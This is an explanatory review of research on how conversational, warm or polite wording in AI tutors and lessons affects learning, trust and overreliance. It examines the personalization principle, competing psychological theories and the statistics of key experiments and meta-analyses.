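# Conversational Style in AI Tutors and Assistants: Effects on Learning, Trust and Overreliance

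## What conversational framing is and how its effects are measured

Conversational framing means presenting information as if it were one side of a conversation. Where a textbook might use the sentence "the diaphragm moves down during inhalation", a conversational version would use "your diaphragm moves down when you breathe in", and might add some encouragement and a question. Teachers have long talked this way, and AI tutors (programs that explain material, set problems and comment on students' work) now usually do too. So do general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which many students use as tutors.

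A conversational style could matter in two ways. People may understand and remember more when a lesson addresses them as a person would. They may also like the system better and believe it more readily, including when it is wrong, even if they learn about as much as they would from a formal lesson. Both effects can occur together, and asking students only whether they enjoyed the lesson cannot separate them.

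### Where an assistant's manner comes from

Most current AI tutors run on a language model, a program that writes a reply one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and adds one of the likely ones. Developers train the model on a very large collection of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts the next piece well. After this training, the model can continue text in nearly any style, so developers have to choose one.

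One way to change an assistant's manner is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, such as thousands of friendly replies. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the new manner carries over into every conversation. It can also have unintended effects, so an experimenter who compares a fine-tuned model with the original has to check that the content of the answers stayed the same. The other way is a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. A system prompt doesn't change the model, and a developer can rewrite the prompt in a minute. Either method can produce a persona, the consistent character and manner that an assistant presents.

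Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used system prompts to build two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both had instructions to keep answers short and link to sources. The warm chatbot's prompt also described it as "a warm, friendly assistant" that uses emojis and human-like language. The neutral chatbot had no instruction about style, because GPT-4.1 was already fairly neutral on factual questions.

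### Five things that "conversational" can mean

Take a short explanation in formal wording:

During inhalation, the diaphragm moves down. The chest cavity becomes larger, the pressure inside it falls, and air flows in through the nose or mouth.

A writer can make this more conversational in at least five ways, and can do each without the other four.

| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Pronouns and direct address | "When you breathe in, your diaphragm moves down. Your chest cavity becomes larger, the pressure inside it falls, and air flows in through your nose or mouth." |
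| Politeness | The explanation stays the same. The exercise after it changes from "Trace the path of the air" to "How about tracing the path of the air?" |
| Warmth and praise | "Great question! This part confuses a lot of people." The formal explanation follows, then "Excellent work so far!" |
| Human-like self-presentation | "I love this topic. It fascinated me as a child." The formal explanation follows. |
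| Turn-by-turn dialogue | "During inhalation, the diaphragm moves down. What happens to the size of the chest cavity?" The next message depends on the learner's answer. |

The pronoun change is the smallest of these and has the longest history in education research. In *What Works with Designing Effective Multimedia Instruction*, Mayer (2025) shows the formal and conversational scripts of the original lungs lesson side by side. Almost the only difference is that the conversational script uses "your" where the formal one uses "the".

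Politeness matters in instructions and corrections because they can offend a student, unlike plain statements of fact, such as one about the diaphragm. *The Politeness Effect* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) uses the linguists Brown and Levinson's theory that everyone has a positive "face" (the wish for approval) and a negative "face" (the wish for freedom from interference). Students in the study were learning to operate a simulation that included a factory. Telling a student "You did not save your factory" threatens positive face, and adding "Save it now" threatens negative face. The tutoring software could phrase the same advice as an order, as a question ("Do you want to save the factory now?"), as what the tutor would do ("I would save the factory now"), or as something for tutor and student to do together.

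Warmth and human-like self-presentation are easy to confuse because chatbots so often combine them. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, keep them apart by asking whom a remark is about. Empathy and validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate) concern the user. Claims to emotions, childhood memories, a family or a body concern the system. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, sorted real chatbot outputs into 19 types of expression that can make text seem human. One of their specimens, from Google's Gemini, reads "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.)

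An experimenter can also change the tutor's stated identity while keeping its manner the same. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a single researcher tutored computer science students over text chat, once under the account name "AI Tutor" and once as "Human Tutor", following the same protocol. Because live tutoring requires improvisation, the study also compared message count, message length and session duration to check whether the researcher had behaved differently in the two roles.

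Experiments often treat the form of a chat and the exchange itself as one thing. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, presented the same information as a static encyclopedia entry, a reply that typed itself out on screen, or a voice assistant's speech. Participants watched or listened but asked no questions. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, presented the same health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The forum version is conversational but attributed to people, which helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of the AI label.

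Real exchange differs from a conversational tone because it changes what the learner does, and a tutor could do it in a cold and formal manner. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes how skilled human tutors do this: they ask leading questions, hint at an error so that the student finds it, and have students put explanations into their own words.

Studies rarely test the components of conversational style one at a time. Ginns, Martin and Marsh (2013), in *Designing instructional text in a conversational style*, found that studies had variously changed pronouns, added sentences addressed to the learner, made the wording more polite, or made the author's views and personality more visible. Even careful designs mix components. Yazan and colleagues had their warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers, so that both gave the same facts, but every warm answer also opened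 with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer that included "I'd be happy to dive in with you". That closing phrase both adds warmth and attributes a feeling to the chatbot. If such a combination has an effect, a designer still has to guess which part caused it.

Wording is only one kind of social cue. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) uses a classification of verbal, visual, auditory and "invisible" cues. A cartoon face or a pleasant voice can accompany any of the five versions above, and an experiment that adds one along with new wording changes two variables at once.

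### The personalization principle and tailoring

The best-known claim about conversational wording is the personalization principle. Mayer's *Personalization, Voice, and Image Principles* defines it as the claim that people learn better from multimedia presentations when the words are in conversational rather than formal style, as when a narrator says "your nose" instead of "the nose". The name is misleading, because the wording is the same for every learner. The reasoning behind the principle, known as social agency theory, is that learners who feel that an author is talking to them try harder to make sense of the lesson.

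Companies that sell "personalized learning" usually mean tailoring, which fits the content, difficulty or style of a lesson to the individual. *Teachy Mini* (2026), a study of a tutoring robot for university students, has a useful scheme for distinguishing tailoring from conversational framing. It counts references to the learner's field of study or hobby, and adjustments to how the learner prefers to proceed, separately from friendliness. One example of a hobby reference compares learning with strength training. A tailored explanation of breathing for a swimmer might start with what happens on surfacing after a dive, and could still be written entirely in formal third-person prose. Using the learner's name falls somewhere between tailoring and conversational framing, because it draws on personal information but doesn't change the explanation.

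### Measuring what people learn

A retention test measures whether learners remember what the lesson stated, such as which way the diaphragm moves during inhalation. They can pass it by memorizing a sentence. A transfer test requires them to apply the lesson to a problem it did not cover, such as explaining why a hole in the chest wall can stop a lung from filling. Air enters through the hole, so the pressure that should draw air down the windpipe no longer falls enough. Mayer judges lessons mainly by transfer, which is presumably why later statements of the principle, such as the one in Mayer (2014), *Principles Based on Social Cues in Multimedia Learning*, describe people as learning "more deeply", where the earlier one used "better".

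An AI tutor, unlike a printed lesson, may still be available during the test. Performance with help is the learner's score when the tutor is available, while an unaided test measures the score without it. A student who pastes every problem into a chatbot may get full marks with help and none without, so only the unaided test shows what the student has learned. A delayed test is better still, because people forget within a week much of what they can repeat after five minutes.

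Perceived learning is the learner's own estimate of how much they learned, usually on a rating scale. It takes little effort to collect, but it is a particularly poor substitute for a test when studying conversational style, because a pleasant manner could easily raise the estimate without changing the test score.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert differences between groups to a common scale, the effect size *d*:

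*d* = (mean of the conversational group − mean of the formal group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. In Mayer's worked example, one group averages 12 on a transfer test, the other averages 10, and both have a standard deviation of 5, so *d* = (12 − 10)/5 = 0.40. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the better group outscores about 66 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. A negative *d* would mean the formal group did better. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

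The same two-point gain with a standard deviation of 2.5 would give a *d* of 0.80, so a study of very similar students can report a large effect from a modest improvement. Readers also can't tell from *d* alone how much data it is based on. With 20 learners in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around a *d* of 0.40 runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, which is consistent with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. With 200 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.2 to 0.6.

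### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is a belief that a system is dependable, and reliance is acting on what it produces. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on how people take advice from AI. People may check the answers of a system they trust, or follow one they distrust because they are short of time. Trust questionnaires also measure different things. Yazan and colleagues asked about chatbots in general as a source of information, whereas Anderl and colleagues had people rate how accurate, trustworthy and believable each passage was. A warm style could plausibly change one of these scores and not the other.

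The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. A higher rate can be good or bad, depending on whether the answers people accept are correct.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

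Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. With a neutral version, people accept 60 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, an agreement rate of 68 percent. A friendlier version raises the rate to 80 percent, which could happen in different ways. If people now accept 72 right answers and the same 8 wrong ones, overreliance is unchanged and underreliance has dropped from 20 cases to 8. If they accept the same 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, the entire increase is overreliance.

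Experimenters have to know when the system is wrong, and the easiest way is to choose in advance which answers will be wrong. Yazan and colleagues gave each participant three correct and three incorrect chatbot answers. This 50% error rate provides enough wrong answers to count, but it is probably far higher than what people encounter when they ask a current model ordinary questions.

Another weakness of the table is that it counts a wrong answer as overreliance even when the person would have given the same answer alone. Many experiments deal with this by asking for an answer first, then showing the advice, then allowing a revision. Under the stricter definitions in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), overreliance occurs only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. Keeping a wrong first answer despite right advice is the opposite failure. Asking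 for an answer first makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, because few people write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot, and doing so may make them harder to sway.

Accepting and rejecting are crude categories for how users respond in a chat. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a long reply can be partly right, that a user may adopt its argument but ignore its recommendation, and that influence builds up over several turns. They suggest additional measures, such as how much of the system's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user opens the sources. In tutoring, a student who accepts only correct answers has relied on the tutor appropriately but may still be unable to solve the next problem alone.

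Dependence is a lasting habit of turning to the system, or a reduced ability to manage without it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from overreliance, which is a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, and note that either can arise without the other. For example, a student may accept a wrong answer from a chatbot they rarely use, or depend heavily on one that is nearly always right. Researchers cannot detect dependence in a one-hour experiment. They need usage records over weeks or months, or an unaided test after access has ended, preferably with a comparison group that never had access.

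## Theories of why a conversational style should help or mislead learners

Psychologists have several explanations of how wording could affect a learner, and more than one could be true. Each describes a series of steps, starting with a phrase like "your diaphragm" and ending with a test score or the learner accepting an answer, in which each step is supposed to cause the next but might not.

### Social agency theory

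Social agency theory, Mayer's explanation of the personalization principle, has five steps:

1. The lesson contains a social cue, such as the word "your" or a human voice.
2. The learner feels that someone is talking to them.
3. The learner applies the habits of conversation, including the assumption that the speaker means to be understood.
4. The learner puts more effort into making sense of the lesson.
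5. The learner ends up with a better mental model and can apply it to new problems.

Schneider, Beege and colleagues (2021), in *The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)*, argue that step 2 applies even when the "someone" is software. They cite research on "computers as social actors", according to which people treat computers socially even when they don't think of them as human. The response varies from person to person, and Schneider and colleagues expect it to be stronger when a lesson has more social cues and when it is interactive. If so, a chatbot that replies to the learner should have a larger effect than a page reworded in a conversational style.

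Step 3 comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by giving enough information but not too much, being truthful, staying relevant and being clear. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison looks pointless, but the listener assumes that the speaker had a reason for it and works out what it might be. Learners may make a similar effort to understand a lesson when it feels like a conversation.

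One weakness of this argument is that readers of a formal textbook presumably also assume the author is trying to explain something, so conversational wording can at most strengthen that assumption. Grice's list also includes truthfulness, so a learner who treats a tutor as a cooperative conversation partner will expect its statements to be true as well as clear. The assumption that prompts learners to make an effort could therefore also make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

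Mayer (2024), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning*, starts from the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work on at once. Three kinds of processing compete for it. Extraneous processing deals with things that don't serve the lesson, essential processing takes in the material, and generative processing makes sense of it. Generative processing depends on the learner's motivation, which conversational wording should increase. The theory therefore predicts that conversational wording leads to more effort and better transfer of what was learned to new problems. The gain should presumably be largest among people who would otherwise not bother, since a student cramming for an exam is already trying.

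When Roxana Moreno, then a graduate student, proposed testing conversational wording, Mayer thought the idea "preposterous" and changed his mind only after a series of experiments succeeded. The theory was built to explain those results, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. A proper test has to measure the steps the theory proposes between conversational wording and learning.

### Self-reference

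Saying "your lungs" might also help even if learners don't imagine a conversation, because people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs* outlines the usual experiment. Participants see adjectives such as "honest" and decide whether each one describes them, or answer a different question about it, such as whether it is positive. After a distracting task, they recall as many words as they can, and they remember more of the words they had related to themselves.

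The standard explanation, given in a meta-analysis by Symons and Johnson (1997), *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, has two parts. People know a great deal about themselves, so they can connect a new item to many things they already know (elaboration). They also link items that relate to the self to one another (organization). In the breathing lesson, someone who reads "your diaphragm moves down" might take a breath, feel their belly push out, and later use that feeling to recall the fact.

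This account predicts that a conversational style will improve retention mainly on topics where learners have relevant knowledge of themselves, even if the lesson doesn't feel friendlier. The style should help with lessons on breathing or eyesight but do little for lessons on how lightning forms.

Wong, Navangul and colleagues (2024) call the classic effect "evaluative" because participants have to reflect on what they are like. Reading "your lungs", however, doesn't require that reflection. *Self-reference promotes vocabulary learning in a foreign language* covers some evidence from a closer case, in which people remember items better when an experimenter merely labels the items as theirs. A possessive pronoun is a label of that kind, but it may add little because readers of "the diaphragm" already know that they have one.

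An experimenter could separate the self-reference and social agency explanations by adding a chatty version that never mentions the reader's body, such as "let's follow the air as it enters the lungs". Social agency theory predicts that this version would also help, while the self-reference explanation predicts that it would not.

### Politeness and face

Wang and Johnson's *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System* connects Brown and Levinson's two kinds of face to motivation: approval supports a student's confidence, and freedom from interference supports a sense of control. A blunt correction can damage both confidence and control, and a discouraged student then puts in less effort. Polite wording should prevent this damage, so it should matter most after mistakes, and any gain in learning should come with a gain in confidence or control.

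Wang and Johnson measured both feelings in a study of Tactical Iraqi, a program that teaches spoken Iraqi Arabic. Adult volunteers trained for an hour on each of two days, with either direct or polite feedback. After a wrong answer, the direct version might tell them to try again, while the polite version might say the question was usually hard and ask "How about we try it again?" The analysis covered 25 people in each group. Confidence in learning the language rose by 0.85 points on the questionnaire in the polite group and by 0.37 in the direct group, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The sense of autonomy was nearly identical, at 3.04 and 3.11. These results support the theory's claim about approval but not its claim about control.

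The polite group did not score significantly higher on the quiz overall, but it did better on questions that required a spoken answer. Wang and Johnson compared the groups on each measure separately, so the study can't show that confidence caused the better spoken answers.

Politeness may also keep a tutor from getting a correction across. One of the program's polite phrases for a faulty attempt was "This utterance needs a little bit more work." Some students will take that to mean they were nearly right.

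### Extra words and limited working memory

The main argument against chatty lessons comes from Mayer's own framework. Working memory used for extraneous material is not available for making sense of the explanation. Mayer's 15 design principles include both the personalization principle and the coherence principle, which is that people learn better when a lesson leaves out extraneous material (an effect size of 0.86 over 19 tests).

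The two principles conflict only when conversational wording adds material, and changing pronouns doesn't. Lindhaus, Bolin and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the role of social agency in explaining the personalization effect*, piloted their questionnaire with two versions of a short text about the heart, a formal one of 174 words and a conversational one of 172. By contrast, "Great question! This part confuses a lot of people" adds nine words to the breathing lesson without explaining anything about breathing.

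People who study animated tutors have had the same dispute. *Do a pedagogical agent's clothing and an animated video's setting affect learning?* contrasts social agency theory with a purely cognitive view, in which an on-screen character is a "seductive detail", interesting but irrelevant. Grice noted that surplus information can cause another problem, because listeners may assume it has a point and look for one. For example, a student who reads that a passage confuses many people may search the passage for a difficulty that isn't there.

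If this account is right, the harm should grow with the amount of chat and the difficulty of the lesson, and shrink when learners can skim at their own pace. Schneider and colleagues mention that people sometimes do worse at complex tasks when another person is present, which is another reason to expect trouble with hard material. That effect has more to do with arousal than with extra words, so even a concise tutor might cause it.

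An older objection is that words like "you" and "I" make training seem less serious. Clark and Mayer, in *e-Learning and the Science of Instruction*, reject this objection because it treats teaching as delivering information. They are right that the learner's effort matters, but a tone that students find frivolous could reduce that effort.

### Warmth as a sign of good intent

A friendly manner could also change how much learners believe, whether or not it changes what they learn. This argument usually starts from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory of how people judge social groups. According to the model, people judge whether a group means well (warmth) and whether it can act on its intentions (competence). For tutors, the argument is that praise and empathy suggest good intent, so learners become less wary and check fewer answers. They should then accept more wrong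 answers as well as more right ones.

The last steps of that chain go beyond the model. People can see someone as kind but not very capable, and a gushing tutor might lose credibility with some students. Good intent also suggests only that an adviser isn't lying. A well-meaning adviser can still be mistaken, and most of the errors that worry teachers are mistakes rather than lies. Warmth would increase overreliance only if learners overlooked the difference between honesty and accuracy. They may well do so, but it takes an experiment to find out.

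The closest support in the literature on learning is indirect. Schneider and colleagues report that parasocial interaction, the one-sided sense of relating to a media figure, is correlated with persuasiveness. But people could also warm to figures because those figures have already persuaded them.

Grice's assumption of truthfulness leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. It would apply to any tutor that seems conversational, even a cold one, whereas the warmth account applies only to a friendly tutor. Comparing a cold conversational tutor, a warm one and a formal text would help distinguish the two explanations.

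### Ease and the feeling of having learned

People judge how well they know something partly by how easily it came to them. This shortcut is reasonable, but it misleads them when the ease comes from the presentation rather than their own knowledge. In a smooth dialogue, each step makes sense as it arrives, and the tutor supplies whatever the student would otherwise have struggled to work out. The student may then conclude that they could do the next problem alone. If this fluency account is right, conversation should widen the gap between how much students think they know and how much they do know. It could also lower later test scores, because students who think they have learned the material stop studying.

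Wang and Johnson's result looks a little like this, since polite feedback raised confidence without significantly raising overall scores. But they asked people how good they thought they were at learning Iraqi Arabic, and did not ask them to predict a score, so the result doesn't show whether the extra confidence was misplaced. To show that, a study has to record confidence and accuracy on the same questions.

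### A direct test with school and university students

Lindhaus and colleagues did record both, in two experiments whose main purpose was to measure the middle steps of social agency theory. They used a 915-word passage about the human eye from a German biology textbook. The conversational version replaced "the" with "your" in 60 places, with minor rewording to keep the text smooth. After reading, students filled in a questionnaire on four facets of social agency, each scored from 1 to 6:

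- conversational character, the sense that the author is present and talking to the reader
- sympathy and emotional connection with the author
- explanatory effect, the belief that the author is trying to make things clear
- task involvement, the willingness to go deeper into the subject

Participants then marked 13 statements as true or false, said whether they were sure of each answer, and solved six transfer problems. The first experiment took place online with 66 university students, some of whom also saw a photo of the supposed author. The photo made no significant difference to learning, so the analysis combined the two conversational groups. The second experiment took place in biology lessons with 77 tenth-grade pupils.

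| Average score | University, formal | University, conversational | School, formal | School, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational character | 2.46 | 3.69 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Sympathy and emotional connection | 3.51 | 3.88 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Explanatory effect | 5.16 | 4.95 | 4.94 | 4.89 |
| Task involvement | 4.06 | 3.87 | 4.15 | 4.07 |
| True-or-false answers correct, out of 13 | 6.90 | 7.09 | 9.31 | 8.97 |

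Readers noticed the wording and found the text more conversational in both experiments. Sympathy rose significantly only among the university students, where the clear difference was between the formal group and the group that saw the photo. Neither task involvement nor learning rose in either experiment, so the chain seems to have broken between steps 2 and 4. One possible reason is that readers of the formal text already rated the author's effort to explain at about 5 out of 6, which left little room for the conversational version to raise that rating.

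How much weight can these null results bear? Less than the paper's sample-size calculation implies. Lindhaus and colleagues planned to detect an effect of *d* = 0.42, the average of the earlier pooled effects on retention and transfer, with an 80 percent chance of success. They calculated that this required 63 people in three groups for the first experiment and 50 in two groups for the second. Those numbers are far too small for *d* = 0.42. They roughly fit *f* = 0.42, where *f* is a different measure of effect size that software for this kind of analysis uses. With two equal groups,

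*f* = *d* / 2

so an *f* of 0.42 is a *d* of 0.84, twice the intended effect. Someone probably entered one measure in place of the other. The experiments really needed about 220 and 180 people. With the samples they had, the chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.42 was only about 35 percent in the first experiment and 45 percent in the second, and both would miss it more than a third of the time.

On transfer, the conversational group did worse in the first experiment (*d* of about −0.29) and better in the second (about 0.21). The combined estimate is almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.34 to 0.34. This is evidence against a medium-sized benefit for this text, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

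The true-or-false test gives weaker evidence. Guessing would produce 6.5 correct answers out of 13 on average, and the university students managed about 7, so the test could hardly have detected a difference in understanding. The pupils scored higher, which Lindhaus and colleagues take as a sign that the lesson mattered more to them, but the pupils were also allowed to consult the text while answering.

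Lindhaus and colleagues note a conflicting result from 2016, when Dutke, Grefe and Leopold used the same text and questions and found that the conversational version did improve learning. Lindhaus and colleagues suggest that conversational wording helps only when something else also raises task involvement, such as material that matters to the learner. This does not fit well with the idea that the wording should help unmotivated students most. A theory that could explain either pattern needs to be more specific about who benefits.

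These data don't support the fluency account either. University students were sure of more answers than they got right, by 18 percentage points after reading the formal text and 16 after the conversational one. Among the pupils, the gaps were 6 and 4 points. Neither difference between the texts was significant, and both ran slightly against the prediction. But changing the pronouns hardly makes a text easier to read, and students rated their confidence while struggling with test questions, when any effect of a pleasant lesson may have worn off. A fairer test would ask people to predict their scores straight after a conversation with a tutor.

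### What each account predicts

Most of these theories grew out of experiments with accurate lessons, which gave researchers little reason to consider wrong answers. The last column below mostly extends each theory's logic to wrong answers, which it was not designed to explain. Most of the theories allow a conversational style to increase liking, so measuring liking does little to distinguish them. A study can distinguish them better by measuring both transfer and the acceptance of errors.

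| Account | Transfer | Liking | Acceptance of the tutor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social agency | Better, through greater effort | Higher | Unclear: effort may expose errors, but learners also assume truthfulness |
| Self-reference | Some gain at most; the main gain is in retention | No change | No change |
| Politeness | Better after corrections, if confidence or control rises | Higher | No clear prediction; soft corrections may leave the student's own errors in place |
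| Distraction | Worse if the chat adds material; no change from pronouns alone | No clear prediction | Possibly higher, if less capacity is left for checking |
| Warmth as good intent | No change | Higher | Higher |
| Fluency | No change or worse, while learners feel they know more | Higher | Higher, if learners who feel they understand stop checking |

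## Experiments that reword a fixed lesson

The cleanest way to test the effect of conversational wording is to write two versions of a lesson, assign each student one at random, and give everyone the same test. The facts and pictures stay the same and students can't ask questions, so a reliable difference in scores has to come from the wording. Most of the evidence for the personalization principle comes from such experiments, many of them by Mayer's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

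### The lightning animation and the botany game

*Engaging students in active learning* (Moreno and Mayer, 2000) reported five of the earliest experiments. Two of them used an animation about how lightning forms, which lasted less than three minutes and ran at a fixed pace. Students heard the explanation in one experiment and read it on screen in the other. The formal script was in the third person. In the conversational script, the narrator said "I", addressed the student as "you" and added remarks along the way. Brom, Hannemann and colleagues later rebuilt the animation in Czech. In *The Role of Cultural Background in the Personalization Principle* (2017), they counted 355 words in the original conversational script and 269 in the formal one.

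Afterwards, students wrote down how lightning works, which tested retention. They then answered transfer questions, such as how to reduce the lightning in a storm, or why there might be clouds but no lightning.

The other three experiments used a computer game about plants, in which an on-screen character guided the student. The conversational groups did better on transfer in all five experiments, but better on retention only in the game. Kapp's *In games and learning interfaces, strive for an interactive conversation interface* reports that these groups produced between 20 and 46 percent more solutions to the transfer problems.

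These are large gains for a change of wording, but the conversational lightning script was a third longer than the formal one. The gains count against the strongest version of the distraction account, in which extra chat always distracts students and lowers their scores. Because of the extra text, the gains also can't be credited to pronouns alone. Czech students who read a close translation quoted remarks such as "now you have your cloud". This remark addresses the student, but it also marks the end of a stage in the causal chain, which a formal script could do with "the cloud is now complete".

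The rewording in the game went further. O'Reilly's *Evidence for Using Conversational Style*, an extract from Clark and Mayer's textbook, compares the two introductions and notes that both give the same basic information. The formal one explains, in the third person, that the program is about which plants survive on different planets. The conversational one tells students that they are about to start a journey, gives them a mission, and has the character promise hints. A student might try harder with the conversational version because someone is talking to them, or because they have a mission.

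Moreno and Mayer used the game again in *Personalized messages that promote science learning in virtual environments* (2004), where some students played on an ordinary screen and others wore a virtual-reality headset. Conversational wording again improved transfer with either display. It also raised students' ratings of the program on qualities such as friendliness, as social agency theory predicts.

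### A one-minute lesson about the lungs

Mayer, Fennell and colleagues (2004) removed most of these complications in *A Personalization Effect in Multimedia Learning*. Their lesson was a 60-second narrated animation about breathing, with a script of about 100 words. The conversational version replaced "the" with "your" in 12 places. It added no story or remarks, and the two scripts were practically the same length.

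They ran the comparison three times, with 62, 27 and 32 students. The conversational group scored higher on transfer by *d* = 0.65 in the first experiment and 1.07 in the second. The difference was also significant in the third, so it must have been at least about 0.7, the threshold for significance on the usual two-sided test with 16 students in each group. Retention did not improve in any of the three.

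Better transfer without better retention fits social agency theory. It is hard to explain with the self-reference account, which predicts the opposite pattern and should apply best to a lesson about the student's own lungs.

The experiments gave much less support to the idea that conversational wording motivates students, since it did not reliably raise their interest. The researchers thought their measure, one or two rating questions, may have been too crude to detect a small change in motivation. That is reasonable, but the middle step of the theory's causal chain still lacks evidence, and the longer questionnaire used by Lindhaus and colleagues did not provide it.

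The samples were also very small. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.1 to 1.2 for the first effect and about 0.3 to 1.9 for the second. Both exclude zero, but they are consistent with anything from a slight benefit to a very large one.

### What the pooled results show

Mayer combines these experiments by counting successes and taking the median effect. Mayer's 2014 chapter lists 17 tests of the principle, of which 14 favoured conversational wording, with a median *d* of 0.79. Mayer (2025), in *What Works with Multimedia Instruction*, counts 13 out of 15, with a median of 1.00. The total fell from 17 to 15 even though researchers published more experiments over that decade, so Mayer must have changed which ones qualify. In a 2021 chapter with Logan Fiorella, Mayer also extended the principle to cover polite as well as conversational style.

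A median also gives a study of 27 students the same weight as a study of 270. Ginns and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 with a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Their averages were lower than Mayer's medians:

| Outcome | Average effect (*d*) | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.54 | Yes |
| Retention | 0.30 | Yes |
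| Ratings of friendliness | 0.46 | Yes |
| Effective cognitive processing, judged by how easy students found the lesson | 0.62 | Yes |
| Ratings of how much the lesson helped them learn | 0.16 | No |
| Ratings of interest | 0.15 | No |

An effect of 0.54 means the average student with the conversational lesson outscored about 71 percent of students with the formal one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.83, and even the smallest effect in that range would justify a change that takes almost no effort.

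Students found conversational lessons friendlier and easier, as someone worried about false confidence would expect. They also scored better on tests, but they didn't reliably say that the lessons had helped them more. If the style mainly created an illusion of learning, the ratings of help should have risen more than the scores. This pattern gives little support to the fluency account for short lessons, though the rows of the table don't describe exactly the same students because not every study measured every outcome.

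A later meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues (2023) covers a wider set of techniques for getting learners to relate material to themselves. *More personal, but not better* (Cavichioli Gomes Almeida, Münzer and Kühl) summarizes the average benefit as small to moderate, roughly in line with the 2013 result. The effect was positive for most material but negative for distressing material. Because Liu and colleagues combined conversational wording with other kinds of self-reference, their average is weaker evidence about pronouns than the 2013 figure.

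In *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?*, Hendrick describes a newer meta-analysis of Mayer's design principles that found a moderate overall effect. That effect is an average over many principles, so it is weak evidence of how well any one of them works. Hendrick also notes that in 2024 Mayer himself asked researchers to work out which learners, lessons and circumstances each principle holds for.

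Published averages can be too high if studies that found no effect go unpublished. *Spoken language*, a research summary from Australian Catholic University, reports some sign of this publication bias in the 2013 meta-analysis. According to the summary, most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were randomized, but Ginns and colleagues did not assess how well each study had guarded against bias.

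Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and many researchers each test it with 16 students per group. Only about one experiment in eight will give a significant result, and those experiments will report an average effect of about 0.9, because smaller measured effects would not be significant with so few students. If only the significant results were published, the effect would look about three times as large as it is.

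By similar arithmetic, if the true effect were 0.54, three experiments the size of the lungs experiments would all succeed only about one time in twenty. Perhaps Mayer, Fennell and colleagues were lucky, the lungs lesson suits this wording unusually well, or other attempts went unpublished. We can't tell which from the figures, but they suggest that anyone repeating the experiment should expect a smaller effect than these three found.

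### The Czech replications

Brom and colleagues made the most careful attempt to repeat the early results. They had already tested conversational wording in a two-to-three-hour simulation that taught Czech university students to brew beer, and had found no benefit. Either the simulation's length or its use of Czech could have been the reason, so they went back to short lessons. If the effect appeared in a five-minute Czech lesson, length would be the likely reason the simulation had shown no benefit.

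The researchers rebuilt the lightning animation with Mayer's advice and made a second one, of similar length and complexity, about how bacteria and fungi clean wastewater. The participants were 278 university and high school students. They could now move on at their own pace, so each lesson took about five or six minutes. The conversational version used the informal Czech word for "you" and included a few remarks to the student.

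| Students | Lesson | Transfer score, formal | Transfer score, conversational | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University (57) | Lightning | 8.05 | 6.91 | −0.45 |
| High school (73) | Lightning | 5.50 | 6.58 | 0.48 |
| University (74) | Wastewater | 7.66 | 7.55 | −0.04 |
| High school (74) | Wastewater | 5.49 | 5.98 | 0.22 |

The only clear benefit was among high school students who saw the lightning lesson. It was about a third the size of the original American effect and became only marginally significant after correction for multiple tests. With all four experiments combined, the advantage on transfer was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.30, which barely overlaps the interval from the 2013 meta-analysis. Retention didn't differ either, and students did not rate the conversational lessons significantly higher for friendliness or interest.

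Many students disliked the conversational style. When asked an open question about the texts, 40 of the 140 students who had a conversational lesson criticized its wording, and one wrote that the texts were "written for little kids". Only 14 of the 138 students with formal lessons made similar complaints. Some students enjoyed the conversational style, and nearly all the specific praise came from those who had read that version.

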